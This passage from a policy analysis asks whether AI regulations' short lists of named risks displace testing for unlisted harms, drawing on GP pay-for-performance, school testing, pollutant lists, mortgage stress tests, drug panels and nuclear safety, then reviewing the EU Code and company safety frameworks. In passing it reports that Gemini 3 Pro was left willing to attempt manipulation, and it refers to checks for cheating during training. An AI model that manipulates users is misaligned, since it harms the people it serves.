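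Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, looked at what happened to work the scheme did not pay for. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 paid indicators and 19 unpaid ones. For each indicator, they projected forward the trend from the three years ending in spring 2003 and compared it with what doctors did in the first and third years of payment.

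In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid indicators rose above their trends, while the unpaid ones as a group stayed on theirs. By the third year, 14 paid indicators were still above trend, but unpaid measurements, such as blood tests and weight checks, were 5.6 percentage points below trend on average. Unpaid prescribing was also below trend, though by less.

Doctors still did more of the work that the scheme did not pay for, overall, than they had before it began. For example, the share of patients with narrowed arteries in their limbs who had a cholesterol test rose from 31 per cent before the scheme to 54 per cent in its third year. The earlier trend had pointed to 64 per cent. Whether these patients lost out depends on whether that trend would have continued without the scheme.

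There is some reason to doubt that the earlier trends would have continued. The scheme began everywhere at once, so Doran and colleagues had no practices outside it for comparison, and six of the paid indicators also fell below trend. For example, practices were paid to test the cholesterol of their diabetic patients, but in the third year they tested 93 per cent of them, against a projected 96 per cent. Doctors may have stopped improving once they had earned the full payment, or rapid early progress may have been bound to slow. Doran and colleagues checked their method by predicting the last year before the scheme from the two years before that, and the errors were small. But that prediction was one year ahead, and the third-year comparison relies on one four years ahead. Unpaid work fell further behind its projections than paid work did, so some displacement is still the most likely explanation.

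In *Record rewards*, Sutton, Elder and colleagues (2010) reached a more optimistic conclusion from 315 Scottish practices. They counted how often doctors recorded five facts about patients aged 45 and over: blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, weight for height, and drinking. Payment for recording these facts depended on the patient's diagnosis. For a heart patient, a practice was paid to record blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, but not weight or drinking.

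Among patients with the conditions that the scheme targeted, recording that the scheme paid for rose by 19.9 percentage points. Unpaid recording for these patients also rose, by 10.9 points where clinical guidelines recommended it and by 5.0 points otherwise. Sutton and colleagues saw "no obvious evidence of effort diversion".

### Why the two studies of doctors disagree

The simplest explanation is that Sutton and colleagues studied unpaid work on patients who were already being seen for paid work. A nurse who is paid to take a heart patient's blood pressure can also weigh the patient and ask about drinking in a minute or two. Steel, Maisey and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Quality of clinical primary care and targeted incentive payments* (2007). Between 2003 and 2005, doctors' performance on 15 unpaid indicators for conditions in the scheme rose from 53 to 64 per cent, while their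 performance for conditions outside it rose only from 35 to 36 per cent.

Unpaid measurements can still suffer when the patient is already in the room, though. Seven of the nine that Doran and colleagues followed fell below trend, and three of those seven were blood tests for patients with high blood pressure, a condition the scheme covered. The scheme paid practices to take these patients' blood pressure but not to take blood, so each test meant an extra step. The extra step doesn't explain every shortfall. Blood-sugar tests for heart patients also ended 5 points below trend, although the scheme paid for cholesterol tests on the same patients and one blood sample can usually serve for both.

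The studies also cover different periods. Sutton and colleagues' data end in the scheme's second year, while Doran and colleagues found the clear shortfall in the third. Neither found that unpaid work had suffered in the first year.

The choice of comparison group matters at least as much. Sutton and colleagues compared changes in recording with changes in unpaid recording for patients who had none of the targeted conditions. If doctors had neglected those patients, the spillover would look larger than it was. For example, if the scheme had reduced unpaid recording for them by 3 points, the true spillover to targeted patients would be 7.9 points, not 10.9, and the study would have missed the loss to the comparison group. Recording rose for every group, but it may have risen more slowly for the comparison group than it would have without the scheme.

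Sutton and colleagues included cholesterol records for patients with high blood pressure in the unpaid group that gained 5.0 points, while Doran and colleagues found that the same kind of record was below its earlier trend by the third year. Both findings could be right, because recording can grow faster for these patients than for others and still more slowly than before.

The evidence is clearer on what happened after doctors stopped being paid for certain tasks. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. Across 31 indicators, recorded quality was typically 12.8 points below trend three years after the government stopped paying for them. The shortfall was 1.9 points for 19 indicators that had never earned money, which seem to be the ones Doran and colleagues followed. Some of the larger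 shortfall may only mean that doctors stopped recording care they still gave. But *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, a study of people with serious mental illness, found that checks of weight, cholesterol and alcohol use changed immediately when payment stopped and again when it resumed. Among the tasks studied, those removed from the list seem to have suffered more than those never on it.

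### Science lessons after school tests

American schools provide the most direct measure of effort shifting between tasks, because teachers report how they spend the week. In 1996–97, Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils met national norms in reading. It also held back pupils in three grades who failed minimum standards in reading or maths. Neither policy counted results in science or social studies.

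Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, measured how pupils' scores changed. Education researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.23 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

| Subject | Counted? | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | 0.23 |
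| Reading | Yes | 0.17 |
| Science | No | 0.08 |
| Social studies | No | 0.05 |

Scores in the two uncounted subjects rose, but by much less. Jacob concluded that teachers had shifted effort away from them, which is plausible, but the table alone can't establish it. Jacob compared Chicago with other large Midwestern cities for maths and reading but not for science, so we can't tell whether science would have gained 0.15 without the policy or nothing at all. The best sign that science suffered comes from the higher-scoring schools, where pupils in the bottom tenth nationally made no gain in science while their strongest classmates gained 0.07. Those weak pupils were the ones schools most needed to get through the reading and maths tests.

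Jacob also found uneven gains within maths. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as arithmetic, which the high-stakes test emphasised, but by only 1.7 points on estimation, reading data and word problems. Scores on a separate state test didn't jump. Schools can neglect parts of even a listed subject if the test covers it narrowly.

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, extended this kind of testing to every state. Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2012), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, compared states that had no similar rules before the law with states that already had them. The law should have changed less in those states, so they show roughly what would have happened without it.

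Teachers in the newly affected states spent 3.6 percentage points more of their core teaching time on maths and reading. Science lost 1.7 points and social studies 1.9, though the science estimate is less certain. Total core teaching time didn't measurably change. Dee and colleagues called the shifts "fairly modest", but science started with only about an eighth of core teaching time. It lost around a seventh of that, or some 20 minutes a week, and social studies lost a similar proportion.

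The law also led schools to spend nearly $600 more per pupil each year, partly on better-qualified teachers. The extra money did not prevent the shift in teaching time, because it did not lengthen the school week. Most of the added time went to reading, where researchers have found no clear improvement in scores due to the law, so some of the science teaching may have been given up for very little gain.

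Less teaching time does not necessarily mean less learning. Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz found that pressure from the same law had neutral or positive effects on science scores in tests with no consequences for schools. Better readers may learn more from a science textbook, and teachers without secure jobs worked longer hours under pressure. However, the study compared schools under more pressure from the law with schools under less, so it would have missed any harm the law did to science learning across all schools.

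States that made science count give some idea of what a longer list does. Judson (2013), in *The relationship between time allocated for science in elementary schools and state*, found that teachers there were significantly more likely than teachers elsewhere to spend at least four hours a week on science, and spent as much time on maths and reading. Science seems to have gained time without taking it from those two subjects. The time may have come from subjects that still didn't count, or these states may already have cared more about science.

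### What decided whether unlisted work suffered

| Unlisted item | What happened | Link to the listed work |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger side of the RAV4 and Rogue | Left much weaker than the driver's side | Separate metal on each side |
| Passenger side of the redesigned Tucson | About as strong as the driver's side | One new design for the whole vehicle |
| Weight and alcohol records for targeted patients | Rose by 10.9 points relative to other patients' unpaid records | Same patient, same appointment |
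| Unpaid blood tests for high blood pressure | Fell below earlier trends by the third year | Same doctors, but an extra procedure |
| Science and social studies lessons | Lost about a seventh of their teaching time | Same fixed school week |

Unlisted work did best where people could do it as part of the listed work. This is the case of negative k in the multitask model, where doing one task makes the other easier. Unlisted work did worst in schools, where every additional minute of reading had to come from something else. The blood tests show that sharing staff was not enough by itself to produce a benefit. The outcome depended on how much extra work the unlisted item required once people had finished the listed one.

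The size of the reward had less consistent effects. Sutton and colleagues found that doctors increased the recording they were paid for most where it earned more money and the standard was stricter. Under the multitask model, a larger reward should also draw more effort away from competing tasks. In schools where over half the pupils qualified for free lunches, which probably faced more pressure from the law, social studies lost 3.5 points of teaching time, compared with 1.9 across all schools. But science lost less in those schools than elsewhere, and Reback and colleagues found that pressure did not lower science scores. Larger rewards give people more reason to neglect other tasks, but whether they do so seems to depend more on what the tasks have in common.

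Displacement could shrink or grow over time. The carmaker that redesigned its vehicle protected both sides, which fits the idea that displacement fades as organisations get time to plan. Doctors showed no shortfall on unpaid tasks at first, but a clear one by the third year. They may have built their routines around the paid tasks, helped by computer prompts about those tasks during consultations. Early results for an AI rule could therefore overstate or understate its lasting effect.

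### Which conditions hold in AI companies

An AI company nearing a launch has a fixed date and few evaluators, so its testing time is limited much as a school's teaching time is. Over a year or two the company can hire more evaluators, whereas a school can't easily add a sixth day to the week. Lists of named risks should therefore displace testing for unlisted harms most when the tests can't start until the final model exists.

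Testers who check simulated conversations for manipulation can also check the transcripts for flattery with little extra work, much as a doctor can do another check on a patient who is already in the room. Anthropic's automated checks for cheating during training could probably be extended just as easily. A study of loneliness among real users, or of discrimination by a landlord's software, shares very little with a test for cyber offence, so it is closer to the blood tests that clinics were not paid to do. Lists of severe risks are therefore more likely to help tests of harms that show up in what a model writes than tests of harms that show up in people's lives.

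Carmakers' patches and redesigns suggest a parallel in AI safeguards. A developer can quickly patch a model with a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, but the filter does nothing for a user in distress. A redesign, such as training the next model to judge when a request could hurt someone, might help with both. Testing for a harm doesn't automatically lead to either step. The maker of Gemini 3 Pro measured manipulation carefully but left the model willing to attempt it.

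The comparison with AI rules is weakest on incentives. British doctors could earn up to a quarter of their income from the scheme, and Chicago's teachers could lose their jobs. New York's largest fine for a first breach is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any large developer the law covers. A delayed launch could cost a developer far more, but under the EU Code the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable. In the car tests, IIHS rated Toyota's RAV4.

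AI rules also seldom reward results. Doctors earned more when more patients had a test, and carmakers won an award when the car performed well. Most AI rules require a developer to assess a risk, publish something about it and follow its own policy. A company may meet the testing requirement with one modest evaluation and gain nothing from a second. It therefore has less reason than a doctor had to move staff from other work, so these rules would probably cause less displacement than was found in clinics and schools. For the same reason, they may also do less to reduce the risks they list.

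The cases also measure somewhat different things. Carmakers changed the strength of vehicles and teachers changed what they taught, which is closer to mitigation than to testing. The nearest equivalent to testing is the IIHS programme, which crashed cars on one side for four years before trying the other. IIHS then found the gap in its own programme with only nine extra crashes (seven small overlap tests and two moderate overlap tests).

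## Evidence from pollution, finance, drug testing and nuclear power on how long lists last

IIHS began rating the passenger side of cars five years after the driver's side. Other organizations have taken much longer to change what they measure. Laboratories around the world still test for 16 pollutants that an American agency picked in the 1970s, and the US government's standard drug test for its own workers left out fentanyl until 2025. These cases help explain why early choices persist, which helps in judging whether the AI lists of 2023 to 2025 might still determine what companies measure in the 2030s. They can't show how often lists persist, because people write about the ones that lasted too long and rarely about those revised in good time.

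### Sixteen pollutants from the 1970s

Polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs) are molecules made of joined rings of carbon atoms. They form when coal, wood or oil burns, and some cause cancer. There are hundreds of them, so laboratories measure a few, usually a set of 16 from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and treat those as representative of the rest.

The set came out of a lawsuit that environmental groups brought against the EPA. The 1976 settlement included a list of 65 toxic pollutants, which Congress added to the Clean Water Act a year later. According to EPA's *Toxic and Priority Pollutants Under the Clean Water Act*, many of the entries were whole groups of chemicals, and no single test covers a whole group, so the agency drew up a second list, of 129 individual chemicals. It kept every chemical that the settlement had named individually. Its other criteria were that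 a chemical had turned up in water at least 2.5 per cent of the time, that industry made it in significant quantities, and that a chemical standard (a sample of known composition that laboratories use to calibrate instruments) was available.

Sixteen of the chemicals were PAHs. Lawrence Keith's personal history of their selection, *The Source of U.S. EPA's Sixteen PAH Priority Pollutants* (2014), notes that little had been published about how or why the agency chose them. Andersson (2017), in *Adieu 16 EPA-PAK*, drew on that history to argue that the 16 suited their original purpose but are now used for another. The selectors wanted compounds that would reveal industrial pollution, especially in water, not the most carcinogenic PAHs. They picked ones that suppliers already sold as standards and that gas chromatography, a common way of separating mixtures, could measure. Yet scientists and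 officials have since used the 16 to judge how toxic a sample is, and German soil-protection law includes them.

The 16 PAHs are poorly suited to that second purpose. In *Time To Say Goodbye to the 16 EPA PAHs* (2015), Andersson and Achten identified three groups missing from the list: larger PAHs, PAHs with carbon side chains, and related compounds that contain atoms such as nitrogen, sulphur or oxygen. Some of the larger PAHs, the dibenzopyrenes, have ten times the toxic potential of benzo[a]pyrene, the best-known carcinogen among the 16. PAHs with side chains are especially common in oil. Yet *Evaluation of the Cancer Risk* (2023) found that studies of air pollution still often relied on the 16 alone.

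*Extensive chemical and bioassay analysis of polycyclic aromatic compounds* (2022) compared soil contaminated with creosote, a wood preservative, before and after engineers treated it with steam. The total for all the compounds measured fell by 92 per cent, from 940 to 71 micrograms per gram, and the total for the 16 listed compounds fell by the same percentage. But compounds containing oxygen nearly tripled, from 8.4 to 24 micrograms per gram. A laboratory that tested only for the 16 would have judged the overall reduction correctly but missed this increase.

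### What keeps the 16 in use

The 16 compounds on the list had an initial advantage because laboratories could buy reference standards for them. The list then created a market for better standards. Suppliers now sell calibration solutions for exactly these compounds, as well as soils and other materials containing precisely known amounts of them, and chemists spent years developing equipment to separate them. David and Arthur described this kind of path dependence.

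Replacing the list is also hard for technical reasons. Andersson gave the example of methylbenzo[a]pyrene, which is benzo[a]pyrene with a one-carbon side chain added. The chain can attach in 12 places, and benzo[a]pyrene is one of 16 arrangements of the same atoms, so a laboratory that wants to measure one version must distinguish it from up to 191 others of the same weight. For many such compounds, nobody has published a way to make a reference standard or done enough toxicity tests to say how dangerous they are. Andersson thought it naive to imagine doing without any standard list.

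The EPA and Congress have also attached legal duties to the EPA's lists. Since 1983 the agency has required states to adopt water-quality criteria for the listed pollutants, and in 1987 Congress required numerical limits wherever the EPA had published criteria. In 1992 the EPA imposed limits on 14 states that had not set them in time. Waterkeeper Alliance's *Updating the Toxic and Priority Pollutant Lists Under the Clean Water Act* (2024), a letter on behalf of 111 organisations, describes other duties that listing a chemical creates for the agency, including writing discharge limits for each industry that releases it. The letter supports adding over 1,000 pollutants for this reason. The same duties may explain why the EPA, which has limited staff, has added none.

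The EPA describes parts of both lists as outdated because they include pesticides that American factories stopped making many years ago. The only changes came in 1981, when the agency removed three chemicals, including one that breaks down by half in water in 38 seconds. The second list is still numbered up to 129, with three numbers missing.

The EPA does regulate some pollutants that are on neither list. But the Center for Biological Diversity, which petitioned the agency in 2023 to update the lists, argues that the EPA has not properly regulated PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals, under the Act partly because it failed to list them. The group wants new rules, so its explanation should be treated with some caution. However, BuildingGreen's *EPA Ignoring Hundreds of Toxic Chemicals in Wastewater* reports a similar finding from the EPA's inspector general, who compared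 the 300 chemicals that hazardous-waste law covers before they reach the sewer with the much smaller number regulated afterwards.

When specialists have replaced the EPA's list of 16 PAHs, they have usually written a separate list for one purpose. In 2005 the European Commission introduced a list of 16 PAHs for testing food, only eight of which are on the EPA's list. The added compounds are known carcinogens, so the new list gives a better estimate of cancer risk. For animals living in sediment, the EPA uses a list of 34 entries, made up of the original 16, two more PAHs and 16 groups of compounds with side chains.

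### Research on familiar chemicals

Researchers, like regulators, keep measuring the same things. In *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011) counted how often chemicals appeared in 119,636 articles from 78 environmental journals between 2000 and 2009. Each of the top 20 appeared in at least 2,000 articles, with copper first at 9,573, and their ranking in 2009 was much the same as in 2000.

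They compared these with 13 chemicals that the EPA had named in 2006 as most in need of research. Together the 13 had 352 mentions in the decade, and five had none. Being named made little difference. As a group, they averaged 36 mentions a year before 2007 and 39 a year in the three years after. Their share probably fell, because the whole literature roughly doubled over the decade. The exception was triclocarban, an antibacterial ingredient in soap, which went from eight mentions in seven years to 35 in the next four.

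The paper's title refers to a line in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. Grandjean and colleagues suggested several reasons why research stays on familiar chemicals. One common instrument measures metals cheaply and can produce hundreds of results a week, enough for a paper. Supervisors who have studied metals suggest them to their students. Funders can easily find experts to review proposals on metals and can predict the results. Studying a little-known chemical may require a new method, and the study may fail.

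Official lists may have contributed, but they are only part of the explanation. Fourteen of the top 20 chemicals are on the EPA's priority list, and five of those are among the 16 PAHs. 1,3-dichlorobenzene, which has been on the priority list since the 1970s, accounts for 242 of the 352 mentions of the neglected 13. But iron, aluminium, cobalt and manganese are in the top 20 without being on the list. Manganese appeared in over 4,300 articles, yet campaigners were still asking the EPA to list it in 2023. Cheap instruments can therefore lead to a great deal of research on an unlisted substance without leading to a rule.

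The 13 chemicals also show how weak a list can be on its own. The EPA asked for research but could not make university scientists do it, and it gave them no easier way to measure the chemicals. Its 1977 list, by contrast, came with legal duties and ready-made standards.

### A stress test that stayed the same

A regulator can name the right risk and still measure it with an old test. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of the American mortgage market, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans in 2008. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate them, and told it to test whether they could survive ten years of falling house prices and extreme interest rates. OFHEO took almost a decade to design this stress test. When it came into force in 2002, prominent economists wrote that the risk of insolvency for a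 company meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

Both companies comfortably passed the test in all 24 quarters it was in use. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how often borrowers default, and it never updated those estimates. To separate this problem from the unexpected housing crash, Frame and colleagues gave the model the house prices and interest rates that actually followed. Even with these figures, the model predicted at the end of 2007 that about 0.5 per cent of loans would default within two years, and about 2 per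 cent did. Over the whole crisis, defaults were four to five times the forecast.

They then re-estimated the same model every quarter on the previous seven years of loans, which roughly halved the errors after 2006. Borrowers' behaviour had changed. In the old data, people who had borrowed over 90 per cent of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed under 60 per cent. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. A third version added local unemployment and house prices, which helped most, along with credit scores and whether borrowers had documented their income.

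The regulator used these forecasts to calculate how much capital the companies needed against losses. For every $100,000 of these mortgages, the three versions gave the following results under OFHEO's own scenario:

| Version of the model | Capital needed at the government takeover | When the need first exceeded the legal minimum of $450 |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | $510 | Third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed |
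| Re-estimated every quarter | $1,700 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added information | $3,700 | Near the end of 2007 |

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that prices would rise slightly for two and a half years and then fall 11 per cent from their peak, but they fell 18 per cent. Frame and colleagues found that, with the actual path of prices and the best version of the model, the companies would have looked short of capital two years before they failed.

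Even that warning might not have saved them. The companies might have had to cut their lending to raise capital quickly, which could have deepened the crisis. No version of the test could have counted loans the companies had yet to make, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

Frame and colleagues suggest that openness may have kept the model in place. The law required OFHEO to disclose the test in full, and OFHEO published every equation and estimate in the Federal Register, which would have made any material change cumbersome. But the same openness let outsiders rebuild the test and see why it had failed. A secret test might have been easier to update, but outsiders couldn't have checked whether the regulator was updating it.

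### Fentanyl and the federal drug panel

President Reagan ordered drug testing for federal workers in 1986, and two years later the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) specified five classes of drug to test for: marijuana, cocaine, opiates, amphetamines and phencyclidine (PCP). The tests still cover five classes, according to SAMHSA, the agency that certifies the laboratories, but HHS has widened some of them. The opiates class, for example, now includes prescription painkillers such as oxycodone.

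Fentanyl is also an opioid, but its chemical structure differs so much from morphine's that standard opiate tests do not detect it. Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 3,100 in 2013 to 28,500 in 2017 and 73,800 in 2022, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. HHS added fentanyl to the panel on 7 July 2025, 12 years after the steep rise began and about three years after deaths peaked.

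Safety+Health's *Fentanyl being added to drug testing programs for federal workers* reported that only three of the 118 people and organisations that commented on the proposal objected to adding fentanyl. The problem was also known well before testing began. The Trucker points out that a law of October 2018, nearly seven years before the first tests, required HHS to determine whether testing for fentanyl was justified.

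The procedure seems to cause much of the delay. People can lose their jobs over a positive result, so it has to stand up to a legal challenge. HHS has to set cutoffs, the concentrations above which a sample counts as positive, for both a quick screening test and a confirmatory test, and certified laboratories must then be able to apply them. The HHS (2025) notice also sets the names laboratories must use in reporting results.

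Other programmes copy the panel, so changes to it take further steps to reach them. The Department of Transportation (DOT), which tests truck drivers, pilots and other safety-sensitive workers, had to propose its own amendment, *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs*. Morgan Lewis' *DOT Proposes Significant Amendments to Drug and Alcohol Testing* (2025) described the proposal as recent in October 2025, so the transport rule was still unfinished three months after federal workers' tests had changed. In March 2026, HHS left its own panel unchanged, according to its *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2026).

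The case shows only how long a list can lag behind a well-known danger. The panel should not be blamed for the deaths, because most of the people who died were not taking federal workplace tests, and a test for fentanyl might have deterred few users. In transport, the department's rules also forbid laboratories to test its samples for drugs outside the panel, so an employer who worried about fentanyl had to arrange a separate test. AI rules have no such restriction, and a developer may test for as many unlisted harms as it likes.

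### Large pipes and small leaks

In the 1970s, American nuclear regulators focused mainly on one accident, the sudden break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water to a reactor. The core stays hot after a reactor shuts down and can melt without water. A break that size would drain the system so quickly that emergency pumps would have to start automatically. Engineers reasoned that a plant that could survive this could also survive smaller leaks.

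The Reactor Safety Study, which a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed for the government in 1975, gave reasons to doubt that. It estimated that a large break would occur about once in 10,000 years of operating a reactor, and a small one, up to two inches across, about once in 1,000 years. With around 70 American reactors in operation, that meant a small break about every 14 years and a large one about every 140. The team also concluded that small breaks contributed more than large ones to the chance of a meltdown, and that operators' mistakes mattered a great deal. A panel reviewing the study in 1978 complained that neither regulators nor researchers had adjusted their priorities to reflect these findings.

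On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened and failed to close. Water escaped for over two hours, as it would through a small break. The emergency pumps, which were designed for a large break, worked, but misleading instrument readings made the operators think the system was too full, so they cut the pumps back. About half the core melted.

The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, found that regulators and the industry had developed a "preoccupation" with large breaks in cooling pipes. They had assumed that if they could control the largest accidents, smaller ones needed little analysis. The commission noted that large breaks require fast automatic equipment, while small ones develop slowly and controlling them depends on people understanding what is happening. The focus on large breaks had therefore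 left operators unprepared for small ones, which were more likely.

A lot of work had gone into the large break. Regulators had held nearly two years of hearings on emergency cooling before setting detailed rules at the end of 1973, and manufacturers designed their plants and computer models to satisfy them. The government had built a test reactor in Idaho, which ran its first large-break experiment with a nuclear core less than four months before the accident. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators there made the same mistake, though at low power and without damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island.

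Priorities changed within months of the accident. Regulators required new analyses of small breaks, better training and new emergency procedures, and the Idaho reactor switched to small-break experiments before the end of the year.

### Causes of persistence and of change

| Case | What stayed in place | What kept it there | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAHs | The same 16 compounds since the 1970s | Standards on sale, established methods, comparable data, state and foreign laws | Separate lists for food and sediment; the 16 remain in wide use |
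| Mortgage stress test | One set of estimates from 2002 to 2008 | Possibly the duty to publish every detail | The companies' insolvency |
| Federal drug panel | Five classes since 1988, without fentanyl until 2025 | Cutoffs, certified laboratories, formal procedure | Rising deaths, an act of Congress, then a new notice |
| Reactor safety | Emphasis on large breaks until 1979 | Faith in the worst case, detailed rules, manufacturers' models | The accident at Three Mile Island |

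Regulators in all of these cases had evidence that something was missing. Default data, death certificates and the government's own reactor study all existed before the change. Knowledge led to more change in the case of PAHs, where specialists wrote better lists for food and sediment without waiting for a disaster. It probably helped that they could add a list for one use without abolishing the old one.

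Keeping a list stable makes results easier to compare, and PAHs are the best example. Because laboratories have measured the same 16 compounds for decades, scientists can compare a riverbed in the 1980s with the same riverbed now, or a German soil with a Chinese one. Changing the list risks making new results hard to compare with old ones. The EPA's list of 34 avoids this because it includes the original 16, so a laboratory can still calculate the old total. The European food list keeps only eight, which gives a better estimate of cancer risk but makes comparison with older results harder. The stress test benefited less from stability because the consistency of its quarterly results hid the growing risk.

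### How far AI resembles these cases

The oldest AI lists date from 2023. At the same age, the federal drug-testing panel would have looked up to date, so nobody can tell yet whether the AI lists will last. They have also changed more often than the older lists in other fields. The EU's list went from six mandatory risks to four before it was final, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list and then named manipulation again within 13 months.

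The tests change even faster. Google DeepMind, for example, has already had to commission harder hacking tests. A chemist can use the same PAH standard for 40 years because benzo[a]pyrene stays the same, but a test of AI capability stops being useful as models improve. A short list of subjects could still last through many generations of tests, so "cyber offence" may well be on the lists of 2035 but measured by new tests.

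When a model scores near the maximum, developers can see that the test no longer measures improvement. A test that keeps giving reassuring results, as OFHEO's did, is more dangerous. xAI's persuasion game could become such a test, because scores might stay low for years while models became much better at changing people's minds in ways the game doesn't measure. Frame and colleagues retrospectively compared predictions with what later happened, and the same check would suit AI. It requires data on real harm, so updating the game would not be enough.

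Switching tests should generally be cheaper in AI than in chemistry, because a developer can download a benchmark without buying an instrument. This is less true of harms whose tests need human volunteers and months of observation, such as emotional dependence. Emotional dependence is much like the EPA's 13 neglected chemicals, while hacking is more like copper, because an automatically graded test is quick to run and likely to give a publishable result. Researchers might therefore keep concentrating on hacking even if governments abolished their lists.

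Keeping data comparable is so far a weak reason to leave AI tests unchanged, because developers replace their tests so often that few long series of results exist. Outsiders would benefit from more of them. A company could follow the approach of the EPA's list of 34 by running some old tests alongside the new ones for several releases.

The biggest disadvantage for AI may be that harms missing from a list are harder to notice. Coroners and doctors recorded fentanyl deaths whether or not workplaces tested for the drug, and those records helped build the case for changing the panel. Nobody outside the AI companies has a similar count of people who become dependent on a chatbot. If developers stop publishing their own estimates, an unlisted harm could grow for a long time before there is enough public evidence to list it.

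## Whether catch-all clauses and revisions make up for a short list

A short list does less harm if developers also have to look for risks beyond it, or if someone updates it in time. Defenders of the AI lists say both happen. The EU Code requires a search for further risks, and companies promise to review their own lists regularly. But the frameworks that the Code's main signatories had published by the end of 2025 named no risks beyond the four that the Code specifies.

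### How the EU Code treats further risks

When a developer compiles its candidate risks under Measure 2.1, it must consider serious incidents that almost happened and information from the AI Office. The Office can therefore raise a new harm without amending the Code. For example, it could publish a warning about emotional dependence, and every signatory would have to consider that warning the next time it compiled its risks.

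Considering a harm doesn't commit the developer to test for it. The developer decides whether the risk is systemic, and in doubtful cases Samwald and colleagues ask it to judge in good faith, based on how probable and severe the harm is. The developer also doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so it could carry over last year's conclusion that a harm was not systemic.

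The open-ended testing in Measure 3.2 could reveal harms that nobody thought to list, but the Code requires it only for risks the developer has already identified. Suppose testers exploring a model's hacking skills notice that it can work out where people live from their holiday photographs. The developer must take that into account when it next compiles its candidate risks, and privacy is one of the Code's examples. But the Code doesn't require anyone to explore the model without a particular risk in mind, so a discovery like this depends on luck.

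Measure 3.1 has a similar gap. Read literally, it requires developers to gather information only for risks they have already identified, even though Measure 2.1 tells them to use this kind of information when they compile candidate risks. Measure 3.1 suggests surveys, interviews with ordinary people and consultations about vulnerable groups, which are good ways to find out whether a chatbot is making its users lonelier.

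If the developer accepts that the photographs pose a systemic risk to privacy, Measure 4.1 gives it more freedom than it would have with cyber offence. It could set a measurable tier, such as the model finding the right street for one person in ten. If it thinks tiers are unsuitable, it may choose another criterion, for instance that its model is no better at this than its competitors'. The acceptable risk would then rise whenever a competitor released a more capable model. The developer must justify its criterion and allow a safety margin.

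| Duty under the Code | Cyber offence | Privacy, if the developer identifies it as systemic | Privacy, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, including open-ended testing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measurable risk tiers | Yes | Only if tiers suit the risk | No |
| Safeguards planned for each tier, and a forecast of when models will pass the highest tier reached | Yes | Only if it uses tiers | No |
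| Model access for outside evaluators | Generally | Generally | No |
| Report to the AI Office | Results and reasons for proceeding | Results and reasons for proceeding | Only how it searched for further risks |

The difference between the first two columns may be smaller in practice, because many companies' thresholds for the named risks are hard to measure too. A late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic's thresholds as mostly qualitative. xAI required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, but it tied neither number to a specific way that harm might come about. Whether a developer identifies a risk at all matters much more, since a developer that leaves a risk out avoids nearly every duty in the table.

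### What companies have added to the four

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company committed to looking for unknown kinds of risk before release, using its own staff or outsiders, and another covered watching for new risks after release. On the first, nine of the twelve scored zero. Amazon scored 10 per cent, which on this scale means a framework barely acknowledges the subject, and G42 and NVIDIA scored 7 per cent.

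The table gives both scores for seven companies that signed the Code's safety chapter and lists the risks their frameworks named at the end of 2025. The entries for Amazon and Microsoft are based on METR's December 2025 survey.

| Company | Risks named | Looking for unknown risks before release | Watching for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | 10% | 5% |
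| Anthropic | CBRN, automated AI research; cyberattacks under study | 0% | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | CBRN, cyberattacks, model autonomy | 0% | 10% |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | CBRN and cyber weapons, loss of control | 0% | 5% |
| Mistral | No framework published | – | – |

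All of these subjects fall within the four risks in the Code, because the Code treats misalignment and automated AI research as possible causes of loss of control. Anthropic and xAI have since added manipulation, another of the four. These companies were filling gaps in their coverage of the Code's list rather than adding risks beyond it.

The scores are harsh, partly because Stelling and colleagues wanted an ambitious benchmark. They also gave no credit for work a company had done but not promised to continue, such as the open-ended red-teaming Anthropic described in 2022. The zeros therefore show that companies had made no firm commitment to search, though some may have been searching anyway.

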